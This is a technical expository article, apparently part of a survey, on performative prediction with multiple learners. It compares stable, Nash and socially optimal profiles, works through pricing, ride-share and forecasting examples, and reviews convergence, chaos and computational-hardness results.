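The forecast of 60 minutes for each of the two roads is an example, because any number of apps could publish it without error if drivers then split evenly. The loss counts only forecast errors, so a loss of zero does not mean that 60 minutes is a good travel time.

A stable profile is also the total optimum in the simpler case where no model changes anyone's data, because each agent then has a separate training problem and the total loss is lowest when each agent's loss is lowest. With a single deployer, this is ordinary supervised learning, where, as Perdomo and colleagues point out, the stable and optimal models coincide.

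A stable profile can differ from the total optimum even when no agent influences its own data. Suppose the two firms' customers ignored a firm's own price but still reacted to its rival's, so that demand was 105 + 0.5·x_j. The stable and Nash profiles would both be a price of 70 for each firm. The total optimum would be a price of 105 for each, because a higher price at one firm sends customers to the other.

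### Changes that end the agreement

When models cannot fit perfectly, a stable profile may differ from the total optimum if the agents are not alike. Suppose two agencies forecast y = 1.2 − θ_1 − 0.1θ_2 plus noise. Both influences have the sign that Piliouras and Yu require, but agency 1 can publish only forecasts between 0 and 0.5, and agency 2 only those between 1 and 2. In the stable profile they publish 0.5 and 1, and the average outcome is 0.6. Agency 1 is 0.1 too low and agency 2 is 0.4 too high, for a total excess loss of 0.17. If agency 1 cut its forecast to 0.46, the average outcome would rise to 0.64 and the total excess loss would fall to 0.162. The first step of the proof fails here because the agencies deploy different models and their gradients point in opposite directions.

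Different loss functions can have the same effect. An agency whose loss heavily penalizes forecasts below 1 would behave much like agency 2.

The stable profile can also differ from the total optimum when a shared loss depends on more than the gap between outcome and prediction. Suppose two apps forecast the same delay, y = 1 − 0.5θ_1 − 0.5θ_2 plus noise, and each app's loss is its squared error plus the delay itself. When an app retrains, it treats the delay as given, so the extra term does not affect its choice. Both apps forecast 0.5, which is accurate, and apart from noise their losses add up to 1. In the total optimum, both forecast 0.625 although the delay is only 0.375. The exaggerated forecasts keep some drivers away, and the total loss falls to 0.875. The apps share their data, loss and models, and both influences are positive. Step 3 fails because a shorter delay no longer affects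 an app in the same way as a higher forecast.

Revenue has this property too. The two pricing firms are identical, but each gains from higher demand whether or not its price fits that demand. In Narang and colleagues' ride-share game, the total optimum likewise differs from both the stable profile and the Nash profile.

*Performative Power* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a market of firms that share one loss function and have equal power to change people's data. As the number of competing firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a stable point of the distribution map that a monopolist would face. If the firms collude, they all choose the monopolist's performatively optimal point. In general, the stable and optimal points can be arbitrarily far apart, so a shared loss does not by itself make the two profiles coincide.

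Models can also change how noisy the data are, and then a stable model may not be optimal even if it fits the average outcome perfectly. In Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, the stable model matches the coin's bias exactly, but a more extreme forecast has a lower loss because it makes the coin more predictable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example with a yes-or-no outcome in which a stable forecast matches the outcome's probability almost exactly but has nearly the highest performative risk of any forecast.

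## How far apart the profiles can be

In the single-firm example, the stable price is 8.75 above the optimal price, and charging it raises the firm's expected loss by about 153. Researchers have proved limits on both the distance between the models and the difference in loss, first for one agent and later for several. These limits are often too loose to be useful, and in some problems the only stable model is the worst one available. With several agents, the profiles can also rank in either order by total loss, so firms that simply retrain can have a lower total loss than firms that work out how their own prices affect demand.

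### A bound for a single agent

A stable model must be close to an optimal one if the data react weakly to the deployed model and the loss rises steeply around the best model. Perdomo and colleagues made this precise with three constants.

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions here is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
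- L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If a data point moves by one unit, the loss changes by at most L_z.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which is its minimum curvature as a function of the model. On fixed data, a model at a distance d from the best one has an expected loss that is at least γd²/2 higher.

Their theorem is that every stable model lies within 2L_zε/γ of every optimal model.

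The proof starts with the data that the stable model produces. The stable model has the lowest loss on those data, so if the optimal model is a distance d away, its loss on them is at least γd²/2 higher. Changing the data to those that the optimal model produces can lower its loss by at most L_zεd. After this change, the optimal model's loss must be no higher than the stable model's loss on the original data, so L_zεd ≥ γd²/2, and therefore d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

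The single firm's price cut from 35 to 26.25 shows both steps. The firm lost about 77 on the old demand and gained about 230 from the extra demand, so it earns 153 less at the stable price of 35.

Perdomo and colleagues also bound this cost by 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ, where L_θ limits how fast the loss changes with the model. The two steps above give a tighter bound of L_zεd − γd²/2, which is at most (L_zε)²/(2γ) for any d.

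In the price example, ε is 1, because changing the price by one unit changes average demand by one unit, and γ is 2. The firm earns the price on each unit of demand, so L_z is the highest price it can charge. If prices can range from 0 to 100, the bound on the distance is 2 × 100 × 1/2 = 100, which is the whole range. The bound equals the whole range for any other maximum price too, so the theorem doesn't narrow down the distance for this firm.

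However, the proof only uses L_z at the optimal model, where a unit of demand is worth 26.25. With that value, the price gap is at most 26.25 and the cost is at most about 172, not far above the actual 153. But a firm could only calculate these limits if it already knew the optimal price.

### When the only stable model is the worst one

A better proof could not remove the problem entirely. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which retraining converges to the only stable model and that model has the highest performative risk of all. The data point is exactly z = εθ, and the loss is

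ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + γθ²/2.

The new constant β measures how much the slope of the loss changes with the data. If the data stay fixed at z, the best model is βz/γ, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ. When ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than one and θ shrinks towards 0, the only stable model. The performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². When ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient is negative and the risk is highest at 0. For any sensitivity ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining therefore converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

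The loss in the price example has this form, with β = 1 and γ = 2, so the range is from 1 to 2. Suppose a firm sells a luxury good whose demand rises with its price, at 1.5 times the price, and can charge anything from 0 to 40. At 40, demand is 60 and the loss is −800. If demand stayed at 60, a price of 30 would be better, with a loss of −900. But when the firm charges 30, demand falls to 45 and the actual loss is −450. The next price is 22.5, with a loss of about −253, and the price keeps falling towards 0, where the firm sells nothing. If the highest possible price were 400, the best loss would be −80,000 and the stable loss would still be 0, so the gap between the two losses grows without limit as the highest possible price rises.

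This is consistent with Perdomo and colleagues' theorem. With a maximum price of 40, their bound is 60, which is more than the width of the price range. Miller and colleagues show that, in their problem, the bound is uninformative in this way whenever ε is above γ/(2β).

ε limits how far the data move but does not specify the direction. In the original price example, a higher price reduces demand, which makes the performative risk more curved and keeps the optimum in the middle of the range. For the luxury good, a higher price raises demand, and the performative risk curves in the opposite direction.

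Stable and optimal models can also be far apart when the data react only weakly to the model, if the loss depends strongly on the data. Miller and colleagues note that a stable model can maximise the performative risk even when that risk is strongly convex. For example, suppose a clinic puts effort x, between 0 and 5, into appointment reminders. The effort costs x² and raises attendance by 0.1x, and each unit of attendance is worth 100. The performative risk is x² − 10x, which is lowest at 5 and highest at 0. A clinic that treats attendance as given considers only the cost of reminders, so it retrains to 0 in one step and stays there.

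### Bounds for several agents

The 2023 journal version of Narang and colleagues' paper includes a bound on the distance between a stable profile and a Nash profile. Suppose that all n agents have the same constants and that ε measures how strongly each agent's data react to a change in the whole profile. The distance between the two profiles is then at most

√n·L_z·ε / (γ − √n·β·ε),

provided that the denominator is positive. For one agent this is L_zε/(γ − βε), which is tighter than Perdomo and colleagues' bound when ε is below γ/(2β) and looser when it is above.

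For the two firms in the price example, with a cross effect of 0.5, √n·ε is about 1.58, and the bound is about 3.8 times the highest price the firms can charge. Two pairs of prices between zero and that maximum are at most about 1.4 times the maximum apart, so the bound is again uninformative. The actual distance is about 17, because each firm's stable price is 12 above its Nash price.

In 2024, Yan and Cao, in *Decentralized Noncooperative Games with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions*, proved a similar bound for agents that also share constraints, such as a cap on the total amount that all firms can sell in one market. They present it as the first upper bound on this distance, although the journal version of Narang and colleagues' paper came out a year earlier. If the agents are identical and equally influential, Yan and Cao's bound is

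Gε/(μ − Lε),

where G, μ and L play much the same roles as L_z, γ and β. The number of agents drops out because their ε measures the agents' influence in a way that makes each agent's share smaller as the number grows.

Yan and Cao also bound the difference in total loss between the two profiles by multiplying the distance between them by another constant. The bound does not show which profile has the lower total loss.

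The researchers tested the gap in a simulated market where five firms decide how much of one commodity to sell in each of three places. Prices fall as the firms sell more, and each place has a limited capacity. At all three strengths of reaction tested (ε = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6), the distance between the quantities their retraining method reached and the Nash quantities settled at about a tenth of the size of the quantities, or less. The distance grew with ε, but total revenue was nearly the same at both profiles. So the gap can be small in practice even where the proved bound is large. The capacity limits may have kept it small, since a binding limit can push both profiles to the same point, as the legal price cap of 25 did for the two pricing firms.

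The journal version of Narang and colleagues' paper also bounds how far the stable and Nash profiles are from the total optimum. These bounds require much weaker reactions, because their denominator is γ(1 − 3ρ), where ρ = √n·βε/γ, and they are informative only when ρ is below 1/3. In the price example ρ is about 0.79, so they are uninformative there. The bounds also cover losses that depend directly on other agents' models, which makes them looser in the usual case, where each agent's loss depends only on its own model. In that case the three profiles coincide when no model affects any data, but the bounds stay above zero.

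### Two ride-share platforms in Boston

Narang and colleagues also compared the profiles in a simulation based on Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. The data, from Kaggle, cover eleven locations. The researchers grouped the rides by fare in steps of $5 and used the rides in each group to set the demand at the nominal fare. Each platform then chose how far above or below that fare to charge at each location.

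The data did not show how riders react to prices, so the researchers made assumptions. If a platform raises its price by 50%, it loses 75% of its demand, and its rival's demand rises by 37.5%, because half of the lost customers switch to the rival and the other half use neither service. Prices at one location don't affect demand at another. To define the loss, the researchers took the loss from the price example, replaced prices with price changes, halved the result, and summed it over the eleven locations.

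The profiles are compared by their efficiency ratio, which is the total loss at a profile divided by the total loss at the total optimum. The losses here are negative, so a ratio below one means that the platforms together earn less than they would at the total optimum. With positive losses, such as prediction errors, a ratio above one would mean a worse result.

For rides with a nominal fare of $10, Narang and colleagues report in a 2022 preprint a ratio of 0.899 at the Nash profile and 0.829 at the stable profile. The platforms therefore fall about 10% short of the best possible total if each accounts for its own influence, and about 17% short if both retrain. They describe the two ratios as fairly close.

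The journal version also finds that the Nash profile does better than the stable profile, but it does not repeat these two figures. It covers nominal fares from $10 to $30 and gives a ratio of about 0.87 at the Nash profile for every fare. At the stable profile, the ratio falls as the fare rises. Part of the difference between the versions may come from the method, because the preprint estimated the profiles by running learning algorithms on samples, while the journal version solved for them using expected losses.

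According to the journal version, Lyft earns more at the Nash profile than at the stable profile, and more still at the total optimum. Uber's earnings rise in the same order, but only slightly. Lyft has less demand at the nominal fare, and the researchers suggest that a smaller firm may have more reason to account for its influence.

The ratios depend on which revenue and costs the loss includes. The loss multiplies demand by the price difference rather than the full fare, so a platform that charges $12 for a $10 ride counts only $2 per ride. Under the assumed reactions, a platform that raised its full fare by 50% while its rival did nothing would keep a quarter of its customers and lose more than 60% of its fare revenue. Adding the same constant to every loss also changes the ratios. In the price example with a cross effect of 0.5, the ratios are 0.960 at the stable profile and 0.980 at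 the Nash profile. A fixed cost of 1500 for each firm would lower them to 0.782 and 0.889 without changing any price.

### Platforms that ignore how demand reacts

In another set of runs, one or both platforms ignored some or all of the effects of prices on demand. A "completely myopic" platform sets its price based on demand at the nominal fare and ignores all reactions, even those that appear in its later records, whereas retraining uses current demand. A "partially myopic" platform accounts for how its own price affects its demand but ignores its rival's price.

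When at least one platform was completely myopic, at least one platform would have earned less at the Nash profile. According to the preprint, this was the platform that was not myopic. When one or both platforms were partially myopic, both would have earned more at the Nash profile.

The two-firm price example, with a cross effect of 0.5, shows why. The table below shows a worked calculation in which a fully informed firm chooses its best price given the other firm's price.

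| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Prices | Firm 1's loss | Firm 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | Fully informed (Nash profile) | 30 and 30 | −1800 | −1800 |
| Fully informed | Retrains on current demand | 31.3 and 40.2 | −1956 | −1617 |
| Fully informed | Completely myopic | 32.8 and 52.5 | −2153 | −861 |
| Completely myopic | Completely myopic | 52.5 and 52.5 | −1378 | −1378 |
| Fully informed | Partially myopic | 29.5 and 26.3 | −1744 | −1766 |
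| Partially myopic | Partially myopic | 26.3 and 26.3 | −1723 | −1723 |

A completely myopic firm charges far too much and loses customers to its rival. The rival does better than at the Nash profile and would lose if the first firm became any better informed. A partially myopic firm overlooks the customers it gains because of its rival's price, so it charges too little and takes customers from the rival. Both firms then do worse than at the Nash profile.

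When both firms in the table are completely myopic, both would do better at the Nash profile. In the Boston simulation, one platform earned less at the Nash profile than when both platforms were completely myopic. This case only partly matches the table, because the two platforms differ in size and the comparison used revenue without the penalty. The journal version cites a corollary in support of the result, but the corollary shows only that a player loses by departing from the Nash profile while the others stay, not that a rival gains.

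### When retraining beats the Nash profile

In the Boston simulation and in the price example with a cross effect of 0.5, the Nash profile has a better total than the stable profile. The order reverses when more of the lost customers go to the rival. If the cross effect is c, demand is 105 − x_i + c·x_j. Solving the same three sets of conditions as before gives a price of 105/(3 − c) in the stable profile, 105/(4 − c) in the Nash profile and 105/(4 − 2c) in the total optimum.

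| Cross effect c | Stable price | Nash price | Price at total optimum | Ratio, stable | Ratio, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30 | 23.3 | 21 | 0.816 | 0.988 |
| 0 | 35 | 26.25 | 26.25 | 0.889 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 30 | 35 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| 0.8 | 47.7 | 32.8 | 43.75 | 0.992 | 0.9375 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 35 | 52.5 | 1 | 0.889 |

At c = 0.8, firms that retrain charge about 4 more than at the total optimum, and firms in the Nash profile charge about 11 less. The total loss is about −4556 with retraining and −4307 in the Nash profile, compared with −4594 at the total optimum. Both firms are worse off in the Nash profile than when they retrain, even though each knows more about its own demand.

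The three-part slope explains the reversal. When both firms charge x, a firm's own influence is Q_i = x and its cross influence is R_i = −cx. Firms that retrain ignore both parts, which sum to (1 − c)x, while firms in the Nash profile ignore only R_i. As c approaches 1, the two parts come closer to cancelling. At c = 1, every customer that one firm loses goes to the other, the two parts cancel, and the stable profile is the total optimum. The Nash profile is not, because its firms still ignore a slope of −x.

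As a share of the price at the total optimum, the stable price is too high by (1 − c)/(3 − c) and the Nash price is too low by c/(4 − c). The total loss is quadratic in the common price, so each efficiency ratio is one minus the square of the corresponding share. The order flips where the two shares are equal. This happens when c² − 4c + 2 = 0, so c = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Both ratios are then about 0.971.

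The errors can also add up. A negative c describes goods that people buy together, such as flights and hotel rooms, where a higher price for one reduces demand for both. Own and cross influence then have the same sign, so leaving out both is worse than leaving out one. At c = −0.5, the stable profile loses about 18% of the best total, while the Nash profile loses only about 1%.

This also shows how much the Boston result owes to its assumptions. Suppose that a firm loses b units of demand for each unit of its own price and that a share k of them goes to the rival. For two identical firms with the same loss as before, the Nash profile has the better total exactly when

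1 − 2k + b(1 − k)² > 0.

Narang and colleagues set k to one half, which makes the left side b/4. This is positive however strongly demand reacts, so for identical platforms, assuming that half of the lost customers switch is enough to put the Nash profile ahead. Uber and Lyft are not identical in the data, so this does not prove that the assumption decided the Boston ranking. A run with a larger share of switchers would help test whether it did.

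The same calculation gives a pattern similar to the journal version's. When k is one half, the ratio at the Nash profile never falls below 8/9 (about 0.889), but the ratio at the stable profile falls towards zero as b grows. For example, if raising its price by one unit loses a firm 20 units of demand, the ratio is 0.90 at the Nash profile and 0.31 at the stable profile. Retraining does badly here because each firm keeps a high price that looks right for the few customers it has left.

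Narang and colleagues say it is an open question how the stable and Nash profiles compare with the total optimum in general, and they repeat this in the journal version even though it adds the distance bounds. Yan and Cao's later result does not answer the question, because it compares the two profiles only with each other. The price example shows that neither profile is always better, even for two identical firms with linear demand. It also shows that no positive lower bound on either ratio holds for every game, since both ratios fall to zero as c approaches 2. Such a large cross effect is unlikely for competing prices, because a firm that raised its price would send its rival more customers than it lost. For c between 0 and 1, neither ratio falls below 8/9 in this example.

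## Whether a stable profile exists and whether retraining reaches it

Suppose a forecast θ between 0 and 1 changes the outcome it predicts. The outcome is 0 if θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. After a forecast of 0, the outcome is 1, so the best forecast is 1. After a forecast of 1, the outcome is 0. Retraining therefore alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, and no forecast is stable. Farina and Perdomo take this example from Perdomo and colleagues. An optimal forecast does exist, because 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 and every other forecast has a higher loss.

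No stable forecast exists in this example because the outcome jumps at a forecast of 1/2. If the outcome varied continuously with the forecast, the 1954 argument about public forecasts would guarantee a stable one. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends that argument to several agents. Suppose each agent chooses from a bounded range of models that includes its endpoints, and has exactly one best model for any data. If these best models change continuously with the deployed profile, at least one stable profile exists, however strongly the data react to the deployed models.

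With two agents, a jump in how outcomes respond to forecasts can rule out a stable profile even if neither agent affects its own data. Suppose site 1's outcome is 1 when site 2's forecast is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while site 2's outcome is 0 when site 1's forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If the forecasts start at (1, 1), retraining moves them to (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and back to (1, 1).

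### The contraction theorem

A stable profile can also exist without retraining ever reaching it. Narang and colleagues proved a condition that guarantees both. Let ε_i be the sensitivity of agent i's data to the whole profile, β_i the rate at which the slope of its loss changes with the data, and γ_i the curvature of its loss. In a separable game, the condition is that

ρ = √((β_1ε_1/γ_1)² + … + (β_nε_n/γ_n)²)

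is below one. Exactly one stable profile then exists, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

The proof compares what happens after two different profiles that are a distance d apart.

1. Agent i's data differ by at most ε_i·d between the two cases.
2. The slope of its expected loss at any given model therefore differs by at most β_iε_i·d.
3. A loss with curvature γ_i resists such changes, so agent i's best model moves by at most β_iε_i·d/γ_i.
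4. Combining the agents' moves as in Pythagoras' theorem, the two retrained profiles are at most ρd apart.

If ρ is below one, retraining brings any two profiles closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining then converges to the one profile that retraining leaves unchanged.

Narang and colleagues warn that a stable profile may not exist when ρ is one or more. For example, suppose the outcome is always one unit above the forecast. Here ρ is one. If forecasts have no upper limit, retraining raises them forever, but if they cannot exceed 10, a forecast of 10 is stable.

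The theorem does not guarantee a low loss. It also applies to the luxury good whose demand was 1.5 times its price (ρ = 0.75), where retraining leads to the worst possible price.

### Who moves whose best response

The number ρ adds up all the influences regardless of who affects whom. Suppose 100 forecasters stand in a ring, and each one's outcome is a constant plus half of the next forecaster's prediction. Then ρ is 0.5·√100 = 5, so the theorem does not apply. But retraining still converges, because if one forecaster changes its prediction by 1, only one neighbour reacts, by 0.5, then the next one by 0.25, and so on.

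Mahrous and Di Pietro found a condition that covers this case. It uses the reflexivity matrix, Γ, whose entry in row i and column j limits how far agent i's best model can move when agent j's model moves by one unit. This limit equals the largest change in the slope of agent i's loss, divided by the curvature of that loss. Multiplying Γ by the list of changes in the deployed models gives a limit on how far each agent's best model can move in one round.

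In the long run, each multiplication by the matrix stretches or shrinks a change by a factor equal to the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If the spectral radius is below one, there is exactly one stable profile, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. For k forecasters in a ring with influence c, the spectral radius is c, while ρ is c·√k. The newer condition, that the spectral radius is below one, therefore guarantees convergence for every c below one, while the older condition, that ρ is below one, guarantees it only for c below 1/√k.

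Errors can grow large before retraining converges. Suppose agent 1's best model moves 10 units for each unit that agent 2's model moves, agent 2 ignores agent 1, and each agent's best model moves half a unit for each unit that its own deployed model moves. The spectral radius is only 0.5, but an error of 1 in agent 2's model causes an error of 10 in agent 1's model in the next round, and agent 1's error takes eight rounds to fall below 1. In one of Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations with 100 agents, the distance to the stable profile also grew before it shrank. Their proof accounts for this by giving each agent a weight, chosen so that the largest weighted error shrinks in every round.

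### Retraining in the price example

For the two firms with a cross effect of 0.5, each firm's retrained price is half of its average demand, so

new x_i = (105 − x_i + 0.5·x_j)/2.

The reflexivity matrix has 0.5 on its diagonal, for a firm's own price, and 0.25 elsewhere, for the rival's price. Its spectral radius is 0.75, so retraining must converge to the stable price of 42. The table shows two runs.

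| Round | Both firms start at 0 | Firm 1 starts at 52 and firm 2 at 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 52 and 32 |
| 1 | 52.5 and 52.5 | 34.5 and 49.5 |
| 2 | 39.4 and 39.4 | 47.6 and 36.4 |
| 3 | 42.7 and 42.7 | 37.8 and 46.2 |
| 4 | 41.8 and 41.8 | 45.2 and 38.8 |

When both prices are equal, each round leaves them a quarter as far from 42 as before, because the rival's price partly offsets the firm's own. A difference between the two prices shrinks more slowly, to three quarters of its size each round. It also changes sign, because the more expensive firm sees low demand and cuts its price while the cheaper one sees high demand and raises its price, so the more expensive firm becomes the cheaper one. In the second run, the difference takes 19 rounds to fall below 0.1. The spectral radius is exactly this slower rate, 0.75, while ρ gives a slightly looser bound of 0.79.

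Real firms estimate demand from samples, so each new price is slightly off. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that the combined effect of these errors stays bounded. In this example, if sampling errors move each new price by at most 1, both prices eventually stay within about 4 of 42.

For a general cross effect c, the spectral radius is (1 + c)/2, which reaches one at c = 1. This is the case in which the stable profile is also the total optimum, with both prices at 52.5. If the firms start at 60 and 45, they swap prices every time they retrain and never settle. Retraining reaches the total optimum in this case only if the two prices start out equal.

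### Above the threshold

Retraining fails more severely when demand reacts more strongly to prices. Suppose each firm loses 20 units of demand for each unit it adds to its price, and half of that demand goes to its rival. The stable price is 8.75. If both firms start at 9, retraining takes them to 7.5 and then to 15, where nobody buys. If neither prices nor demand can be negative, the firms then alternate between 0 and 52.5 and never settle at the stable price, even though they started only 0.25 above it.

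More cautious firms would reach the stable profile. If each firm moved only a tenth of the way to its recommended price, any small error would shrink in every round, and both prices would settle at 8.75. Such damping leaves the stable profile unchanged, because a firm already at its recommended price does not move. Retraining on all past records has a similar effect, since each new round then counts for less. The two firms that swapped 60 and 45 would both charge 52.5 in the third round and stay there.

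Plain retraining can still reach a stable profile when the spectral radius is above one, because the reflexivity matrix contains only the size of each influence and doesn't show when influences cancel. Suppose site 1's outcome is 1 + 0.8(θ_1 + θ_2) and site 2's is 1 − 0.8(θ_1 + θ_2). Every entry of the matrix is 0.8, so the spectral radius is 1.6. But the two outcomes always add up to 2, so the forecasts sum to 2 after one round, and both are stable after two.

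Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can succeed quickly in every system above the threshold. They construct a family of problems whose spectral radius is 1 + δ, where δ is at most one. A hidden signal in the data is either positive or negative, and its sign determines which side of zero the stable profile lies on. As δ shrinks, the two possible stable profiles move further apart, and Mahrous and Di Pietro make the data noisier. For about 1/(2δ) rounds, no method can reliably tell the two cases apart, and a wrong guess adds at least a fixed amount of loss per round, so the total excess loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With δ = 0.01, this period lasts about 50 rounds.

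Sharing data would not help in these problems, because the proof holds even when the learner sees every agent's data and models. But the result covers only one specially built family of problems, with noise that depends on δ, and only a limited number of rounds. Mahrous and Di Pietro say that it does not imply every system above the threshold is unlearnable, and that it is still an open question which ones are learnable.

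### Convergence by penalty

To check any of these conditions in advance, an agent would have to know how data react to models that nobody has deployed. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, replace part of this knowledge with something agents can estimate as they retrain. They measure how much the slope of an agent's loss changes between rounds, relative to how far the profile moved. If s_i is the largest such ratio for agent i, and γ is the curvature that all the losses share, retraining converges when

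γ > √(s_1² + … + s_n²).

The theorem requires twice this curvature when samples are finite. The measure combines β_i and ε_i into one number, so agents do not have to estimate the distance between whole distributions, which requires a very large sample when the data have many dimensions.

The condition still has to hold for every profile in the region that retraining covers, including those the agents never deployed. This excludes jumps such as the one in the opening example. The estimate can also be too low. If the two firms in the price example start with equal prices, their prices stay equal, so their records never show the slower process that governs price differences.

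When the curvature is too low, Zhong and colleagues' algorithm, SIR², raises it by adding a penalty on large parameters to each agent's loss. Retraining then converges, but to a stable profile of the game with the penalized losses, not the original game. In the opening example, the estimated ratio is 2, and with the settings from their experiments the algorithm adds 1.1θ² to the loss. Retraining then settles at a forecast of about 0.48. The outcome at that forecast is 1, so a forecaster without the penalty would move to 1.

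The penalty can also change the result where retraining already works. If the two firms with a cross effect of 0.5 estimated their ratios correctly, the algorithm would add 0.66x² to each firm's loss. The stable price would fall from 42 to about 27.5, and the sum of the original losses would rise slightly, from −3528 to about −3506. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularization can remove the meaningful equilibria.

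Zhong and colleagues compared SIR² with five other methods, including plain retraining, in three simulated games.

| Game | Measure | SIR² | Plain retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two platforms that predict an outcome | Sum of the platforms' errors | 0.027 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| 28 countries that export crude oil | Total revenue, weakest to strongest reaction | $618 billion to $448 billion | $85 billion to $64 billion |
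| Uber and Lyft in Boston | Total revenue, weakest to strongest reaction | $228,000 to $215,000 | $208,000 to $50,000 |

SIR² had the best average result in every setting and settled within about ten rounds. But these scores do not measure how well it finds the stable profile of the original game, because the penalty changes that profile. In the oil game, countries that each maximise their own revenue export more than is best for all of them together. The penalty discourages changes from their 2021 export quantities, which alone could account for much of the extra revenue. In the prediction game, the error was the same to four decimal places at all four strengths of reaction. This would make sense if the penalty kept the models close to zero, where they barely affect the data.

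### Chaos among many learners

Damping works only if it is strong enough for the number of agents. Piliouras and Yu studied this in the game of funds that predict the same price, where the stable profile is also the total optimum. In their model, each agent adjusts its weights gradually, multiplying each one by e^(−η × slope) and then rescaling them to add up to one. This shifts weight toward features that would lower the loss. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move in one round.

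Piliouras and Yu prove that, for fixed influences, the agents converge to the stable profile if their learning rates are small enough, under some technical conditions. They also prove that, for a fixed learning rate and two features, the system becomes chaotic once the total influence L is large enough. If each new agent adds the same influence, any fixed learning rate eventually becomes too high.

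Their simulated example shows how this happens. The stable weight on the first feature is 0.7. Suppose all the funds start with the same model and each has an influence of 0.5. Full retraining multiplies any error in the weight by −L, so it fails to converge even with two funds, where L = 1. Gradual learning at η = 0.05 multiplies a small error by 1 − 0.21(1 + L). With 17 funds, this factor is −0.995 and the error slowly shrinks. With 18, it is −1.1 and the funds overshoot by more each time.

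With 28 funds, L is 14. If the weight starts at 0.2, the next values are 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472. Each fund's expected loss is 473.5 at the stable weight and about 673 at a weight of 0.998. In Piliouras and Yu's simulation of this case, the weights and losses were still fluctuating after 100 rounds. If the funds cut their learning rate to 0.01, small errors would shrink by more than half in each round. The safe rate depends on the influence of all the funds together, so a fund cannot calculate it from its own influence alone.

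Piliouras and Yu use Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke's formal definition of chaos. A system is Li–Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that the sequences from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly separate by at least some fixed distance. Piliouras and Yu show that the learning rule has a cycle that repeats every three rounds, which implies chaos by a theorem of Li and Yorke.

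The definition requires only that some starting points behave this way, and the proof covers only the case where all funds start with the same model. The result therefore does not show that most starting profiles lead to chaos. The proof also requires the stable weights to stay away from an even split as L grows.

### Stable models that are hard to find

Anagnostides and colleagues show that no method, including retraining and gradual learning, is likely to find a stable model efficiently in every case. They prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above one. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though finding one may be hard. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and they include finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. An efficient method for finding stable models would therefore make every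 problem in PPAD efficiently solvable, which researchers consider unlikely.

The proof encodes a hard fixed-point problem in the way the data react to the deployed model. Take any function T for which it is hard to find a point x with T(x) = x. Suppose that, after model x is deployed, the best model for the resulting data is x plus a small step towards T(x). Model x is then stable only if T(x) = x, so finding a stable model solves the original problem. Because the step is small, ρ is only slightly above one. For a tolerance of 0.001, there are hard problems with ρ at about 1.07.

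These problems can be as simple as a squared-error loss with data that respond linearly to the model, as long as each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. Without such limits, finding a stable model only requires solving a set of linear equations. The limits make it necessary to also determine which parameters are at 0 or 1, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

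Anagnostides and colleagues consider a single agent, but their result also matters for many agents. When the loss is a sum of squared errors, one for each parameter, each parameter has its own training problem, so one agent with 1000 parameters has the same stable points as 1000 agents with one parameter each.

Another proven limit does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. If a method can learn about the data only by deploying a model and seeing which model retraining produces, the number of deployments it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case. An efficient method does exist when ρ exceeds one by a small enough margin for the desired tolerance. These limits concern the worst case as problems grow, so the two-firm price example can still be solved by hand.

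### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo avoid these obstacles by weakening the definition of stability. They let the agents choose at random from several profiles. Such a mixture is stable if no agent could lower its average loss by always using one model instead, with the data held fixed.

Agents can reach an approximately stable mixture with any no-regret method. Regret is the difference between an agent's total loss so far and the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. A method is no-regret if the average regret per round goes to zero, whatever data the agent faces. Farina and Perdomo prove that if every agent uses such a method, the uniform mixture of all the profiles they have deployed is approximately stable, and the approximation improves as the agents continue. To draw from this mixture, the agents pick one past round at random and all redeploy their models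 from that round.

The proof is short because low regret and stability have nearly the same definition. Low regret means no fixed model would have done much better on the data the agent saw. Stability requires the same for the distributions those data were drawn from. The two can differ only through sampling error, which averages out because each sample is drawn after the models are chosen. The proof needs bounded losses but assumes nothing about how people react, how strongly they do so, or how many agents there are.

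In the opening example, a forecaster can retrain on all past outcomes instead of only the latest. After an initial forecast of 0, the forecasts are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on. They approach 1/2, while the outcome keeps alternating between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo's formula puts the forecasts slightly below 1/2 instead of slightly above, but the limit is the same. Over many rounds, a fixed forecast of 1/2 would have had almost the same loss, so the mixture of these forecasts is approximately stable. No single forecast in the mixture is stable, because retraining on only the latest outcome would change it to 0 or 1.

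With several agents, a stable mixture also requires all of them to use their models from the same round, so they need a shared random signal. If each agent drew its own round, they would deploy combinations of models that they had never deployed together, and the theorem would not cover the resulting data.

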